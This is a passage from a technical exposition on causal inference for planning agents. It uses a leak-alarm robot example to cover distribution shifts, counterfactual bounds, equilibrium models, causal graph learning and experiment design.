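A distribution shift is a change, after training, in the process that generates the agent's environment. Interventions can represent a very wide range of such changes. Setting every variable can produce any single combination of values, so a mixture of such settings can produce any distribution over the same variables, as Richens and Everitt note. Describing a shift as an intervention therefore says little by itself, but it becomes useful when the shift affects only a few tables, because the agent can then keep the rest.

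*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) applies this to planning. Its example is a delivery rover that learned its policy in a city with mild weather and then has to work somewhere else, where friction, visibility and mechanical stress may differ. An ordinary POMDP planner cannot identify which mechanism has changed. In a causal POMDP, each state variable has its own transition table and can have as parents the latest action, variables at the previous step and some variables at the same step. A shift is then a change to particular tables.

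They write the change to a variable as a matrix, in which each row shows how one old value spreads over the new values. Suppose a weak battery makes the alarm miss half of its rings:

$$A_\sigma=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row and column stand for ringing and the second for silence. The matrix cuts the probability of an alarm from 0.9 to 0.45 during a leak, and from 0.05 to 0.025 without one.

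Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that some matrix of this kind turns any given distribution into any other. Their construction chooses the matrix according to the parents' values. This matters because applying a single matrix to the whole table can never make the alarm more informative about its parents, though it can make it less so. With a single matrix, even the modest sensor upgrade described earlier, which cut false alarms from 0.05 to 0.01, would need an entry slightly greater than 1.

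The data may also fail to identify the matrix. Suppose a fair coin starts to land heads three times in four. Perhaps half of the tails now become heads, or all the tails become heads and half of the heads become tails. Both changes produce the same frequencies.

When the agent knows the shift, it replaces the affected tables and plans as usual. When it does not, it needs a set of candidate shifts, including "no shift", with a prior probability for each. It then tracks a joint belief $b(s,\sigma)$, the probability that the world is in state s and that shift σ is in force. After taking action a and observing o′, it updates the belief by

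$$b_{\text{new}}(s',\sigma)\;\propto\;\mathbf{1}[\,s'\text{ agrees with }o'\,]\;\sum_{s}\Big(\prod_i T_i(v'_i\mid a,\mathrm{pa}_i;\sigma)\Big)\,b(s,\sigma).$$

The agent uses each candidate's tables to predict the next state, drops the states that conflict with the observation, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

A single reading of the alarm shows why the robot needs a joint belief about the battery and the leak. Suppose it initially gives a probability of 0.1 to a leak and 0.1 to a dead battery, which would keep the alarm silent, and then it hears no alarm.

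| Battery | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.010 | 0.876 |
| Dead | 0.011 | 0.102 |

The probability of a leak is now about 0.022 and that of a dead battery about 0.114. If the robot stored only those two numbers and multiplied them, it would put the chance of a leak with a dead alarm at 0.0025, less than a quarter of the correct figure. The joint belief also helps the robot choose a test. If it presses the alarm's test button and hears nothing, it can conclude that the battery is dead, so the earlier silence was not evidence against a leak and the probability of a leak returns to 0.1.

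The agent has to compare complete plans under such a belief, each consisting of a first action and a response to each possible later observation. A plan's expected value is an average over states and shifts, weighted by the belief, so it is a linear function of the belief. The value of the best plan is the maximum of a finite number of these linear functions, so it is piecewise linear and convex. Many POMDP algorithms rely on this property. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that it holds here, although it fails under some kinds of uncertainty about the transition probabilities. In effect, the unknown shift becomes another hidden part of the state, which stays constant while the plan runs.

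The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. The right mathematical form does not make planning fast. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 2 plans of one step, 8 of two steps, 128 of three and 32,768 of four, before the algorithm discards any. The set of candidate shifts can also become very large. If each of thirty tables could have changed in one known way, there are over a billion combinations. The agent cannot recognise a shift that the designers left off the list, since its prior probability is zero.

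### What would have happened otherwise

Every interventional figure so far has assumed that the arrows are correct and that there are no hidden common causes. Even if both assumptions hold and every table entry is exact, the network cannot determine the answers to most counterfactual questions.

Suppose the robot can reach one wall switch, X, and a second switch, U, is in a locked room. Someone sets U each evening by tossing a fair coin. Y is the state of a lamp, on or off. In one building, X is disconnected and the lamp follows U, so Y = U. In another, the switches are wired like those on a staircase, and the lamp is on when their positions differ, so Y = X xor U.

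These are two structural causal models, in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and a noise term, here the coin. They give the same causal network over X and Y. In both buildings the lamp is on half the time for either position of X, whether the robot watches the switch or moves it. But on any given evening, moving X never changes the lamp in the first building and always changes it in the second.

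The robot could tell the buildings apart by flicking its switch twice in one evening, because the hidden switch stays in the same position. A model with two time steps could represent this experiment. But after a broken pipe has ruined a floor, nobody can restore the evening exactly as it was and run it again with the pipe intact.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, originally a conference paper from 2000, work out how much one can still conclude. They define three quantities for a cause x and an effect y:

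- the probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that y would not have happened without x, given that both did happen;
- the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that x would have produced y, given that neither happened;
- the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that y would happen with x and would not happen without it.

If nothing confounds X and Y, then writing x′ and y′ for the absence of x and y gives

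$$\max[0,\;P(y\mid x)-P(y\mid x')]\;\le\;\mathrm{PNS}\;\le\;\min[P(y\mid x),\;P(y'\mid x')].$$

We can derive these limits by sorting nights into four types: those when the floor would be damaged with or without a leak, only with a leak, only without one, or in neither case. The first type makes up an unknown share *a* of nights. In the table, damage has probability 0.80 with a leak, so the second type has share 0.80 − *a*, which is PNS. Damage without a leak has probability 0.02, and this includes *a*, so *a* is between 0 and 0.02. PNS is therefore between 0.78 and 0.80.

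For the lamp, the same reasoning allows *a* to take any value from 0 to 0.5, so PNS can too. PNS is 0 with the disconnected switch and 0.5 with the staircase wiring. The network is equally exact in both examples, but it nearly determines the counterfactual answer for the floor and leaves a wide range of answers possible for the lamp.

The robot can now answer the earlier question of whether a floor ruined after a pipe leak would have been ruined without the leak. The probability of necessity (PN) for the leak is between 0.975 and 1, so the probability that the floor would have been ruined anyway is at most 0.025. For the lamp, PN can be anything from 0 to 1.

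Assuming monotonicity narrows the range to a single value. Monotonicity here means that a leak never prevents floor damage that would otherwise have occurred. This removes the "only without a leak" nights, so a is exactly 0.02 and PNS is exactly 0.78. PN becomes 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, P(y|x)/P(y|x′). The leak's relative risk is 40, so PN is 0.975. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a relative risk above 2 as the test of legal responsibility. Without confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees a PN above 0.5 even if monotonicity fails, because the formula is then still a lower bound.

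Tian and Pearl give broader formulas for cases where something confounds cause and effect. These formulas combine experimental and observational data, which together can reveal more than either alone. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds such formulas give by using whatever part of the causal diagram is known.

For an exact answer, the designer needs the structural causal model, including the functions and the distribution of the noise. In the lamp example, observational and experimental frequencies over X and Y cannot determine these, however much data is collected, so someone has to inspect the wiring. Designers sometimes specify a function unintentionally. If they treat the noisy-OR as a literal mechanism, they assume that the leak and the background causes each either produce damage or have no effect. This makes the model monotonic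 and commits them to a PNS of 0.78. Designers who use the noisy-OR only to fill in the table make no such commitment.

### Feedback and systems at rest

Structural equations can contain cycles, which a Bayesian network's graph cannot. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013) point out in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* that the formalism still works when cycles are allowed, which leaves open what cyclic equations mean. One can read them as update rules that run until the values stop changing, or as a description of the equilibrium of a system of differential equations. Under either reading, the equations may have more than one solution or none. If two yes-or-no variables copy each other, both can be "yes" or both can be "no". If one copies and the other negates, no pair of values satisfies both equations.

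The usual reply is to unroll the cycle in time, as in the dynamic networks described earlier. The variable that copies and the one that negates then take turns changing. This takes more computation and requires time steps short enough to separate each cause from its effect, with data recorded at each step. Often the only data are single readings from systems that have already settled.

Such readings can go wrong, as a drainage pit shows. Water enters the pit at 2 litres a minute, and the drain lets out half a litre a minute for every centimetre of depth. The pit settles at 4 cm, where outflow equals inflow. With a drain twice as wide, it settles at 2 cm, and the outflow is again 2 litres a minute. In records of settled pits, outflow depends only on inflow, so a network fitted to them needs no arrow from depth to outflow. Its predictions are right if someone changes the inflow or the drain.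 But if the robot uses a hose to hold the depth at 6 cm with the original drain, the outflow rises to 3 litres a minute, while the network still predicts 2.

Dash and Druzdzel (2001) proved that a general class of acyclic equilibrium models must fail in some such way, because they violate a postulate required for causal inference. Every model in the class also contains variables that one cannot manipulate without making the system unstable and leaving it with no equilibrium. Dash (2005), in *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium*, compared two orders for modeling an intervention. One can let the system settle and then edit the model of its resting state, or edit the dynamics and then let the system settle. Causal reasoning with the equilibrium model is safe only if both orders give the same result.

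A cyclic structural causal model is enough for the pit if we know which equation belongs to which variable. At rest, inflow equals outflow, but that equation does not show which variable adjusts to make them equal. The differential equation shows that depth adjusts, because the gap between inflow and outflow changes it. The balance equation therefore belongs to depth. Holding the depth fixed deletes that equation and leaves the drain's equation in place, which gives the right answer of 3. The overview *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) identifies this labelling of equations as the condition under which the construction of Mooij and colleagues works.

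Blom and colleagues found that even this fails for a basic enzyme reaction. An enzyme binds to a substrate to form a complex, which then releases a product and frees the enzyme. Fresh substrate flows in and product flows out. The free enzyme and the complex always add up to the same total, so where the reaction settles depends on how much enzyme it started with. At the reaction rates in their simulations, the substrate settles at 0.80 if the total is 1, and at 0.31 if the total is 2.

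They prove that no structural causal model over the four settled concentrations can capture this. If any three concentrations are held fixed, the fourth settles at a value given by its own rate equation, so a correct model must contain an equivalent equation. Repeating this for each concentration determines all four of the model's equations. These equations do not include the starting amounts and together have many solutions, so the model cannot determine which one occurs.

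Blom and colleagues propose a causal constraints model, which lists equations along with the interventions under which each one holds. In an enzyme reaction, for example, the total amount of enzyme stays constant unless someone intervenes on the free enzyme or the enzyme-substrate complex. In a market, supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price. The ideal gas law holds under every intervention, so the model has no solution if someone sets an impossible combination of pressure and temperature, whereas a structural causal model allows the intervention.

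Building such a model requires the differential equations, the quantities they conserve and the starting conditions, and the model does not yet have an intuitive graph. The lack of a graph is a serious drawback for designers who chose a network because they could read it. If nobody can intervene on the complex, however, an ordinary structural causal model with the starting amounts as inputs is enough to describe the other three concentrations correctly.

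### Setting a total that has several parts

It may also be unclear which intervention a value refers to. Spirtes and Scheines (2004) observe in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* that causal models usually assume that "it matters not how we set" a variable. In their hypothetical example, total cholesterol is the sum of HDL cholesterol, which protects against heart disease, and LDL cholesterol, which causes it. Each can be low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when one is high and the other is low.

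| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In an imaginary population, HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL, independently, in 40%. Setting total cholesterol to medium gives a 0.1 probability of heart disease if the treatment raises HDL and lowers LDL, and 0.8 if it lowers HDL and raises LDL. Among people with a medium total, the rate of heart disease is therefore about 0.61. A network with a single arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease would give 0.61 as the effect of setting the total to medium, but neither treatment produces that rate.

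Spirtes and Scheines suggest that an honest answer might report both possibilities, place a prior over the ways of setting the total, or say "can't tell". They call it misleading to give one possible answer as if it were the only one, which is what an ordinary randomised trial does. A trial of one drug gives a single estimate of the effect of total cholesterol, and nothing in the result shows that another drug with the same effect on the total could have produced the opposite result.

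The ambiguity can affect some outcomes and not others. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching medium total cholesterol give a heart disease rate of 0.3, so the effect on heart disease is well defined. But HDL also causes another disease, with probability 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the effect on that disease still depends on how the medium total is reached.

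Binned variables have the same problem. In the earlier example of the warping floorboard, "low" meant a depth of 1 or 2, and the probability of warping was 0.1 at one depth and 0.3 at the other. Setting the depth to "low" could therefore result in either probability, even if the designers know the full distribution of depths.

The remedy is to model the parts and treat the total as a definition. This works only if someone has identified the parts and can measure them. Definitions are also difficult to represent in a standard causal model, because it lets a user set the total and both parts to values that do not add up. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) allows variables that have no equation of their own, so a modeller can state such relations separately. The background conditions may then not determine the values of the other variables, even if the model has no cycles, and the modeller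 has to specify those values as well.

### Changes that no intervention represents

An intervention changes how existing variables get their values but cannot add a variable. Suppose a window starts to let rain in on one night in ten, independently of leaks. With the noisy-OR figures used earlier, the designer can account for this in the floor's table by raising the "no leak" entry from 0.02 to 0.069 and the "leak" entry from 0.8 to 0.81. The network then gives the correct overall risk of damage, 0.143, but the robot still cannot work out the benefit of closing the window, because the network has no node for the window. To add nodes itself, an agent needs a way to propose and compare new structures, along with data that include the new variable.

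Richens and Everitt also exclude selection, in which the process stays the same but only some cases enter the records. Suppose the building's log contains only nights when the alarm rang or the floor was damaged. The alarm then appears to protect the floor, because the floor was damaged on 54% of the logged nights with an alarm and on all of those without one. Nights with neither an alarm nor damage were left out of the log.

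One can represent this by adding a node for "entered in the log", with arrows from the alarm and the floor, and conditioning on it. The node is a collider, so conditioning on it creates a dependence between the alarm and the floor that has nothing to do with how alarms or leaks work. This repair requires knowing how cases got into the log, and even that may not be enough, because one cannot tell from the log alone how many quiet nights it omits.

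Other agents cause a different problem because they can adapt to an intervention. A table can describe the habit of a night porter who checks the pipes whenever he hears the alarm. But if he learns that the robot has switched the alarm off and starts checking the pipes every hour, the robot's intervention on the alarm has changed the porter's own table, which modularity rules out. Richens and Everitt note that, because agents adapt in this way, the common assumption of independent mechanisms amounts to assuming that the process behind the data contains no agents.

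If the porter's new habit is predictable, the designer can add "knows that the alarm is off" as a parent of the porter's checks and fill in both rows of the probability table. To predict a response that nobody has observed, the designer has to give the porter a decision node and work out what he would choose. This requires specifying what the porter knows, can do and wants, and assuming how well he pursues his goals. If the porter is also trying to predict the robot, the designer has to solve for both policies together, as in a game, and there may be more than one solution.

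## How an agent learns the arrows

The interventional figures so far all came from a graph that the designers supplied, but an agent can also learn the arrows from data. Records of what happened usually narrow down the graph without fixing every arrow. To determine the rest, the agent has to experiment or rely on assumptions that the records can't confirm.

### What records alone can settle

The reversed leak network from earlier, A → L → F, gives the same joint probabilities as the correct one, so a robot using it would never discover the mistake by watching for more nights. Silencing the alarm doesn't change the risk of floor damage, which stays at 0.098. But the robot would put the probability of a leak at 0.012 after silencing the alarm, and would conclude that the risk of floor damage had fallen to 0.029.

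Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, proved that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they share two features:

- the same adjacencies, meaning that the same pairs of variables have an arrow between them, in either direction;
- the same unshielded colliders, which are patterns a → c ← b with no arrow between a and b.

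D-separation determines two features of a graph: which variables are adjacent, and which are colliders between two non-adjacent variables. If an arrow joins two variables, no set of other variables separates them. If no arrow joins them, the set containing both variables' parents separates them. When c is adjacent to both a and b, which are not adjacent to each other, c belongs to no set that separates a from b if it is a collider, and to every such set if it is not. According to *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026), two graphs share both features if and only if they can represent exactly the same distributions.

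Three graphs therefore fit the robot's records equally well: the fork A ← L → F and the chains A → L → F and F → L → A. The collider A → L ← F does not fit, because it would make alarms and damage independent, whereas damage accompanies 54% of alarms and 3% of silences. The robot can infer only the undirected pattern A – L – F.

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, makes a more general claim about three levels of questions, from observational to interventional to counterfactual. For a given structural causal model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that gives the same answers as it does at the lower level also gives the same answers at the higher one. According to the theorem, as *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states it, the models in which this happens have measure zero, so the answers at one level almost never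 determine all the answers at the next.

"Almost always" here means that exceptions can exist but take up no room in the space of possible models, just as a line drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that the step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because without assumptions, observational data never determine every interventional distribution. Exceptions first appear at the next step, from interventions to counterfactuals. For example, if the floor were never damaged without a leak, the limits derived earlier for the probability of necessity and sufficiency would meet at exactly 0.8. This case requires a table entry of exactly 0, which takes up no room among all possible entries, but an engineer can still build a system that has one. The theorem therefore can't be used to estimate how often exceptions occur in real buildings.

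An agent can still draw causal conclusions from records if it makes assumptions, for instance that there are no hidden common causes. The conclusions then depend partly on those assumptions.

### Searching for a graph

Even the graphs that records can rule out are too many to check one by one. The number of directed acyclic graphs on $n$ labelled variables is

$$g_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(-1)^{k+1}\binom{n}{k}2^{k(n-k)}g_{n-k},\qquad g_0=1.$$

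In each term, $k$ variables have no parents and can have arrows to any of the others. The alternating signs correct for double counting. The formula gives 25 graphs for three variables, 543 for four, 29,281 for five and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten.

Suppose the robot has records from 100 nights:

| | Alarm, damage | Alarm, no damage | Silence, damage | Silence, no damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
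| No leak | 0 | 5 | 2 | 83 |

A score-based search gives each graph a number and looks for the highest. A common score is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the records under a graph, averaged over all the tables it could have. With Dirichlet priors on the rows, the average has an exact formula:

$$P(D\mid G)=\prod_i\prod_j\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_{ij})}{\Gamma(\alpha_{ij}+n_{ij})}\prod_k\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_{ijk}+n_{ijk})}{\Gamma(\alpha_{ijk})}.$$

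The index $i$ runs over the variables, $j$ over the rows of a variable's table and $k$ over its values. The $n$'s are real counts, and the $\alpha$'s are the imaginary counts described earlier. Counts without a $k$ subscript are row totals. $\Gamma(m)$ is $(m-1)!$ when $m$ is a positive whole number. With one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no", a row with $n_1$ real cases of "yes" and $n_0$ of "no" contributes $n_1!\,n_0!/(n_1+n_0+1)!$.

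A greedy search then goes as follows:

1. Start with a graph that has no arrows.
2. Score every graph that differs from it by one added, deleted or reversed arrow and has no cycle. Only variables whose parents change need new terms.
3. Move to the best of these graphs, and repeat until no change raises the score.

On the 100 nights of data, the best first step is to add L → A, which multiplies the score by about 10 million. Adding L → F then multiplies it by another 9.7 million. Adding F → L instead would raise the score by exactly the same factor, so the software has to break the tie arbitrarily. A further arrow from alarm to floor would divide the score by about 7, so the search stops. The formula has no explicit penalty for complexity, but a larger table spreads probability over more possible data, which lowers the score unless the extra rows improve the predictions.

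The imaginary counts can also create a preference among equivalent graphs. As a first step, adding A → L multiplies the score by only 7.8 million, although it is equivalent to adding L → A. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) explains that the K2 prior, which adds one imaginary case per entry, makes an effect's values likely to be more evenly spread than its cause's. Here the alarm rang on 14 nights and leaks happened on 10, so the prior slightly favours the leak as the cause. The BDeu prior instead divides a fixed number of imaginary cases equally among the entries of each table, so equivalent graphs score the same. A designer who finds a strongly favoured arrow in a learned network should therefore check which prior was used.

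Greedy search can stop at a graph that no single change improves, even though a better graph exists. Exhaustive search is seldom practical, since finding the highest-scoring graph is NP-hard once variables may have two parents, as David Chickering proved in 1996.

A constraint-based search tests for independences instead. The best-known version is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Suppose the log also records rain through the window (R), which damages the floor, and insurance claims (C), which follow damage. The true graph is A ← L → F ← R, with F → C. The algorithm has four steps:

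1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected line.
2. Delete the line between any pair that is independent. Then do the same for pairs that are independent given one neighbour of either variable, then given two, and so on, and note which set separated each pair. Rain separates from leaks and alarms at once, alarms separate from damage given the leak, and claims separate from everything else given the damage.
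3. Wherever two lines meet at c and the outer variables have no line between them, make c a collider if it was not in the set that separated them. Leaks and rain were independent without knowing about the floor, so L → F ← R.
4. Direct any remaining line whose other direction would create a new unshielded collider or a cycle. C → F would form a new collider with L → F, so the arrow runs F → C.

With rain recorded, the algorithm can therefore determine that the arrow runs from leak to floor, which it could not do from the three-variable log. It still returns the line between leak and alarm without a direction.

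The tests are PC's main weakness. Only one of the 100 nights had a leak without an alarm, so the records provide almost no evidence about whether the floor depends on the alarm during a leak. PC treats a failure to detect a dependence as independence, and an error in one test can make arrows elsewhere in the graph point the wrong way. Scoring, by contrast, can keep several good graphs with their relative probabilities, which the agent can use to choose an experiment.

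### Pressing the test button

To determine the direction of the arrow between alarm and leak, the robot can press the alarm's test button on 20 nights and check the pipe each time. The trials must be independent, so the nights should be far enough apart that the robot does not count the same leak twice. It should also choose the nights at random, because pressing the button only when it suspects a leak would bring back the original correlation.

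If the alarm caused leaks, as in A → L → F, two-thirds of the presses, or about 13, would produce a leak. Under the fork, leaks would occur at their usual rate, so the robot would find about 2. If it finds exactly 2, that result is about 1.3 million times as probable under the fork. A single press with no leak would favour the fork by a factor of only 2.7.

The chain F → L → A also predicts 2 leaks, so pressing the button cannot distinguish it from the fork. Timestamps can distinguish the two in this case if the log shows that the damage came after the leak.

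*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments needed for a larger network whose variables an agent can randomise. Randomising only one of a pair of variables shows whether it affects the other. Randomising neither shows whether the two are adjacent, and randomising both shows nothing about the pair. For each pair, the agent needs either one experiment that randomises only one variable and another that randomises neither, or two experiments that each randomise a different variable without the other.

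If an experiment can randomise only one of $N$ variables, $N-1$ experiments suffice, and in the worst case they are all necessary. If it can randomise any number independently, $\lfloor\log_2 N\rfloor+1$ are enough. One way to see why is to give every variable a binary number and randomise, in each experiment, those with a 1 in a particular position. Any two numbers differ somewhere, so every pair gets a directional test, and a final round of passive observation can supply the adjacency tests. Thirty variables then need 5 experiments instead of 29. For intermediate cases, with at most $k$ variables randomised at once and $k<N/2$, the number is

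$$\left(\frac{N}{k}-1\right)+\frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k.$$

With 32 variables and four at a time, this gives 15.

These results give the number of experiments, not the number of trials. They assume that each experiment reveals the independences exactly, and that the system has no hidden common causes, selection or feedback. They also describe the worst case, where every pair of variables is adjacent. If the robot already knows the pattern A – L – F, randomising the leak alone would settle both directions.

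Causing leaks at random is not an attractive experiment, so an agent needs to compare what experiments would teach it with what they cost. Eberhardt and colleagues credit Kevin Murphy and, independently, Simon Tong and Daphne Koller with asking in 2001 which single intervention would be most informative, given a probability for each graph. One measure is the expected fall in uncertainty about the graph $G$:

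$$I(e)=H(G)-\sum_y P(y\mid e)\,H(G\mid e,y),$$

where $e$ is an experiment, $y$ a possible result and $H$ the entropy in bits. If the robot considers the fork and both chains equally likely, one trial has the following value.

| Experiment | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Stage a leak and check alarm and floor | 0.74 bits |
| Press the test button and check the pipe | 0.25 bits |
| Prevent a leak and check alarm and floor | 0.04 bits |

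The agent would learn the most from staging a leak, but that would probably ruin the floor. Pressing the button three times would do almost no harm and teach it at most about as much, but no number of presses can distinguish the fork from F → L → A.

Sometimes the environment changes without the agent causing it. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that a model with the right arrows would then adapt fastest, so an agent could infer the arrows' direction from the speed of relearning. For example, the better alarm sensor described earlier changed one table in the correct network and two in the reversed one. Le Priol and colleagues tested the conjecture on pairs of variables with 20 values each. When the change was to the cause, the wrong model started at least 20 times as far from its new optimum as the correct model did from its own, measured by squared distance between parameters.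 But when the change was to the effect, the wrong model sometimes adapted faster. Under a prior like K2, the correct model was still faster on average over an equal mix of the two kinds of change. How much an agent can infer from adaptation speed therefore depends on knowing something about which variables tend to change.

### Curiosity-driven agents and switching graphs

Some arrows hold only in certain circumstances. Pushing a door opens it if it is unlocked and does nothing if it is locked. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that learns a set of causal graphs and the conditions that determine which one applies. Similarly, the alarm's other causes stop mattering while it has no power, but this agent has to discover such conditions itself.

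A neural encoder assigns each state of the environment to one of a small number of codes. A decoder turns the code into a probability for every possible arrow. The agent earns a reward for intervening in states where the arrows are uncertain, as measured by the total entropy of their probabilities. After setting a variable, it compares how well it predicts each of the other variables with and without the intervention, and adjusts the arrow probabilities accordingly. A penalty discourages unnecessary arrows.

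Unlike the expected information in the table above, this reward is given for uncertainty itself, whether or not the experiment is likely to reduce it. The agent may therefore keep investigating an arrow that no available experiment can resolve.

The experiments used two simulated environments, Chemical and Magnetic. Chemical has ten objects, each in one of five colours, and changing one object's colour can change the colours of objects that depend on it. In the "fork" setting, these dependencies form a fork-shaped graph when the root object is red and a fully connected graph otherwise. The "chain" setting replaces the fork with a chain. In Magnetic, a robot arm interacts with a fixed box and a movable ball, which attract each other only when both are red.

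For the Chemical tests, the researchers corrupted two, four or six objects with noise and averaged the results of eight runs. The closest competitor overall was FCDL, an earlier method that also learns several graphs.

| Setting | New agent | FCDL |
|---|---|---|
| Fork, 2 corrupted: accuracy | 63.2 ± 13.9% | 57.8 ± 9.9% |
| Fork, 6 corrupted: accuracy | 50.0 ± 8.6% | 47.7 ± 6.7% |
| Chain, 2 corrupted: accuracy | 52.0 ± 6.6% | 50.7 ± 10.1% |
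| Chain, 2 corrupted: reward | 13.8 ± 3.8 | 11.2 ± 3.5 |
| Magnetic: reward | 3.19 ± 0.14 | 2.77 ± 0.45 |

The new agent had a higher average than FCDL in every comparison, but its leads were small relative to the spread between runs. Both did far better than an ordinary neural network, which reached 31% in the first setting. The evidence that experimenting helped is mixed. Removing what Zhao and colleagues call intervention verification cut accuracy from 63.2% to 48.3% in the first setting, but raised it slightly, from 49.8% to 50.6%, in the chain setting with four corrupted objects.

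The agent does not need to know the number of graphs beforehand. When it had four codes for two real graphs, it learned near-duplicates and performed well, but with too few codes it had to merge different graphs. People can inspect the arrows, but the rule for switching between them is in the neural encoder.

Zhao and colleagues note that outside simulation, interventions use resources and some states may be unreachable. They give a method for working out which states an agent can reach. In their example, the agent can set only one of two binary variables, but the system swaps the two values after every step, so the agent can eventually produce all four combinations.

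### Cancellations and exact copies

Both kinds of search usually assume faithfulness, meaning that the only independences in the data are those implied by d-separation in the true graph. The assumption fails if two effects cancel exactly.

Suppose a leak (L) damages the floor (F) but also sets off the alarm (A), which starts a pump. During a leak, the probability of damage is 0.1 if the alarm rings and 0.8 if it fails. Without a leak it is 0.17, because the building is generally damp. A leak triggers the alarm nine times in ten, so the overall probability of damage during a leak is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, the same as without one. Leaks and damage are therefore statistically independent, even though leaks cause damage. PC deletes the line between them and, because they are independent without conditioning on the alarm, makes the alarm a collider. The learned graph, L → A ← F, wrongly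 shows floor damage setting off the alarm.

A slight change to any of these numbers would break the balance. Verma and Pearl cite a result by Spirtes and colleagues that, under reasonable assumptions, such coincidences have measure zero. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* observes that researchers often justify causal assumptions by arguing that they exclude only a negligible part of the possible models. The argument is weaker for engineered systems, because good controllers are designed to cancel disturbances. A pump that always removes water as fast as it enters will keep the depth steady however much the leak varies. Near-cancellation can also look like independence in a small set of records.

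Deterministic relations cause a different failure. Suppose the alarm rang exactly when the pipe leaked. Floor damage would then be independent of either variable given the other, so PC would delete the lines connecting damage to both, even though both predict it well. An experiment can separate the two by making the alarm ring when the pipe is not leaking.

### Common causes, recorded and unrecorded

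When the log includes a common cause, an agent can correct for it. Suppose the night porter ran a floor pump on 80% of nights with a leak and 10% of nights without one. During a leak, the pump cuts the probability of damage from 0.8 to 0.3. Without a leak, the probability is 0.02 whether or not the pump runs. In the log, the floor was damaged on 15% of nights with the pump and 4% of nights without it. The pump looks harmful because 47% of the nights with it had a leak, compared with 2% of the nights without it.

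Back-door adjustment removes this bias by comparing like with like:

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z).$$

The variables $Z$ must block every path from X to Y that starts with an arrow into X, and must not include anything that X affects. Here, adjusting for the leak is enough. The risk of damage is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.048 with the pump and 0.098 without it, so the pump roughly halves the risk. Adjusting for the depth of water after pumping would be a mistake, because the pump prevents damage by reducing that depth.

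The agent can't do this calculation if the log has no column for leaks, but it may still be able to tell from the data that a variable is missing. Suppose the log records alarms (A), floor damage (F), random presses of the alarm's test button (B) and spilled drinks (S), which also damage the floor. The true graph is B → A ← L → F ← S, where L is the unrecorded leaks. Alarms and damage remain dependent whichever recorded variables the search conditions on, so it keeps a line between A and F. Button presses are independent of damage, so the line must have an arrowhead at A. Spills are independent of alarms, so it must also have an arrowhead at F. An arrow in an ordinary causal graph can't point both ways, so this result indicates that the log is missing a variable.

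Verma and Pearl represented a hidden common cause of A and F with a double-headed arrow, A ↔ F. They also considered a case where every graph that fits the data contains a → b, but b happened before a. One way to resolve the conflict is to suppose that an unknown variable causes both.

Ancestral graphs develop this idea. In these graphs, an arrow a → b means that a causes b, perhaps indirectly, and that b does not cause a. A double-headed arrow means neither causes the other. The graph can omit hidden variables, so a search does not have to guess how many there are. The FCI algorithm, an extension of PC, uses independence tests to find the features shared by all ancestral graphs that fit the data. It puts a small circle at any end of a line that remains uncertain.

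The robot can therefore still answer some questions from an incomplete log. From A ↔ F, it can conclude that silencing the alarm leaves the risk at 0.098, even though it has never seen a record of a leak. It could not conclude this from a log containing only alarms and damage, because both ends of the line would be uncertain. Identifying the hidden variable and adding it to the model is a separate problem.

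### Logs and the agent's own experience

Learning from a log of someone else's actions is risky because that person may have known things that are missing from the log. Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that an agent is in a better position when it learns from its own actions. Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards, and "online" means that the agent acts in the environment while it learns.

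In their example, a player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot from there scores if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not, and each is healthy with probability 1/2. A coach who sees positions and shots, but not anyone's health, finds that half of the shots from close range score. If the coach orders a player near the goal to shoot, the chance of scoring is only 1/4, because the player may be injured. A coach who plans with the recorded frequencies would therefore value a policy of shooting half the time from close range at 1/3 of a goal, when the correct value is 1/6. A player who learns from their own shots knows their own health, so when healthy they get 1/2 for both the observed scoring rate and the chance of scoring if ordered to shoot.

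The argument rests on a lemma about causal Bayesian networks. If the evidence $x$ includes all the parents of an action A, then

$$P(y\mid x,do(a))=P(y\mid x,a).$$

This is because the two joint distributions differ only in the action's table. Once the values of the action's parents are known, that table contributes the same constant to every case, and the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

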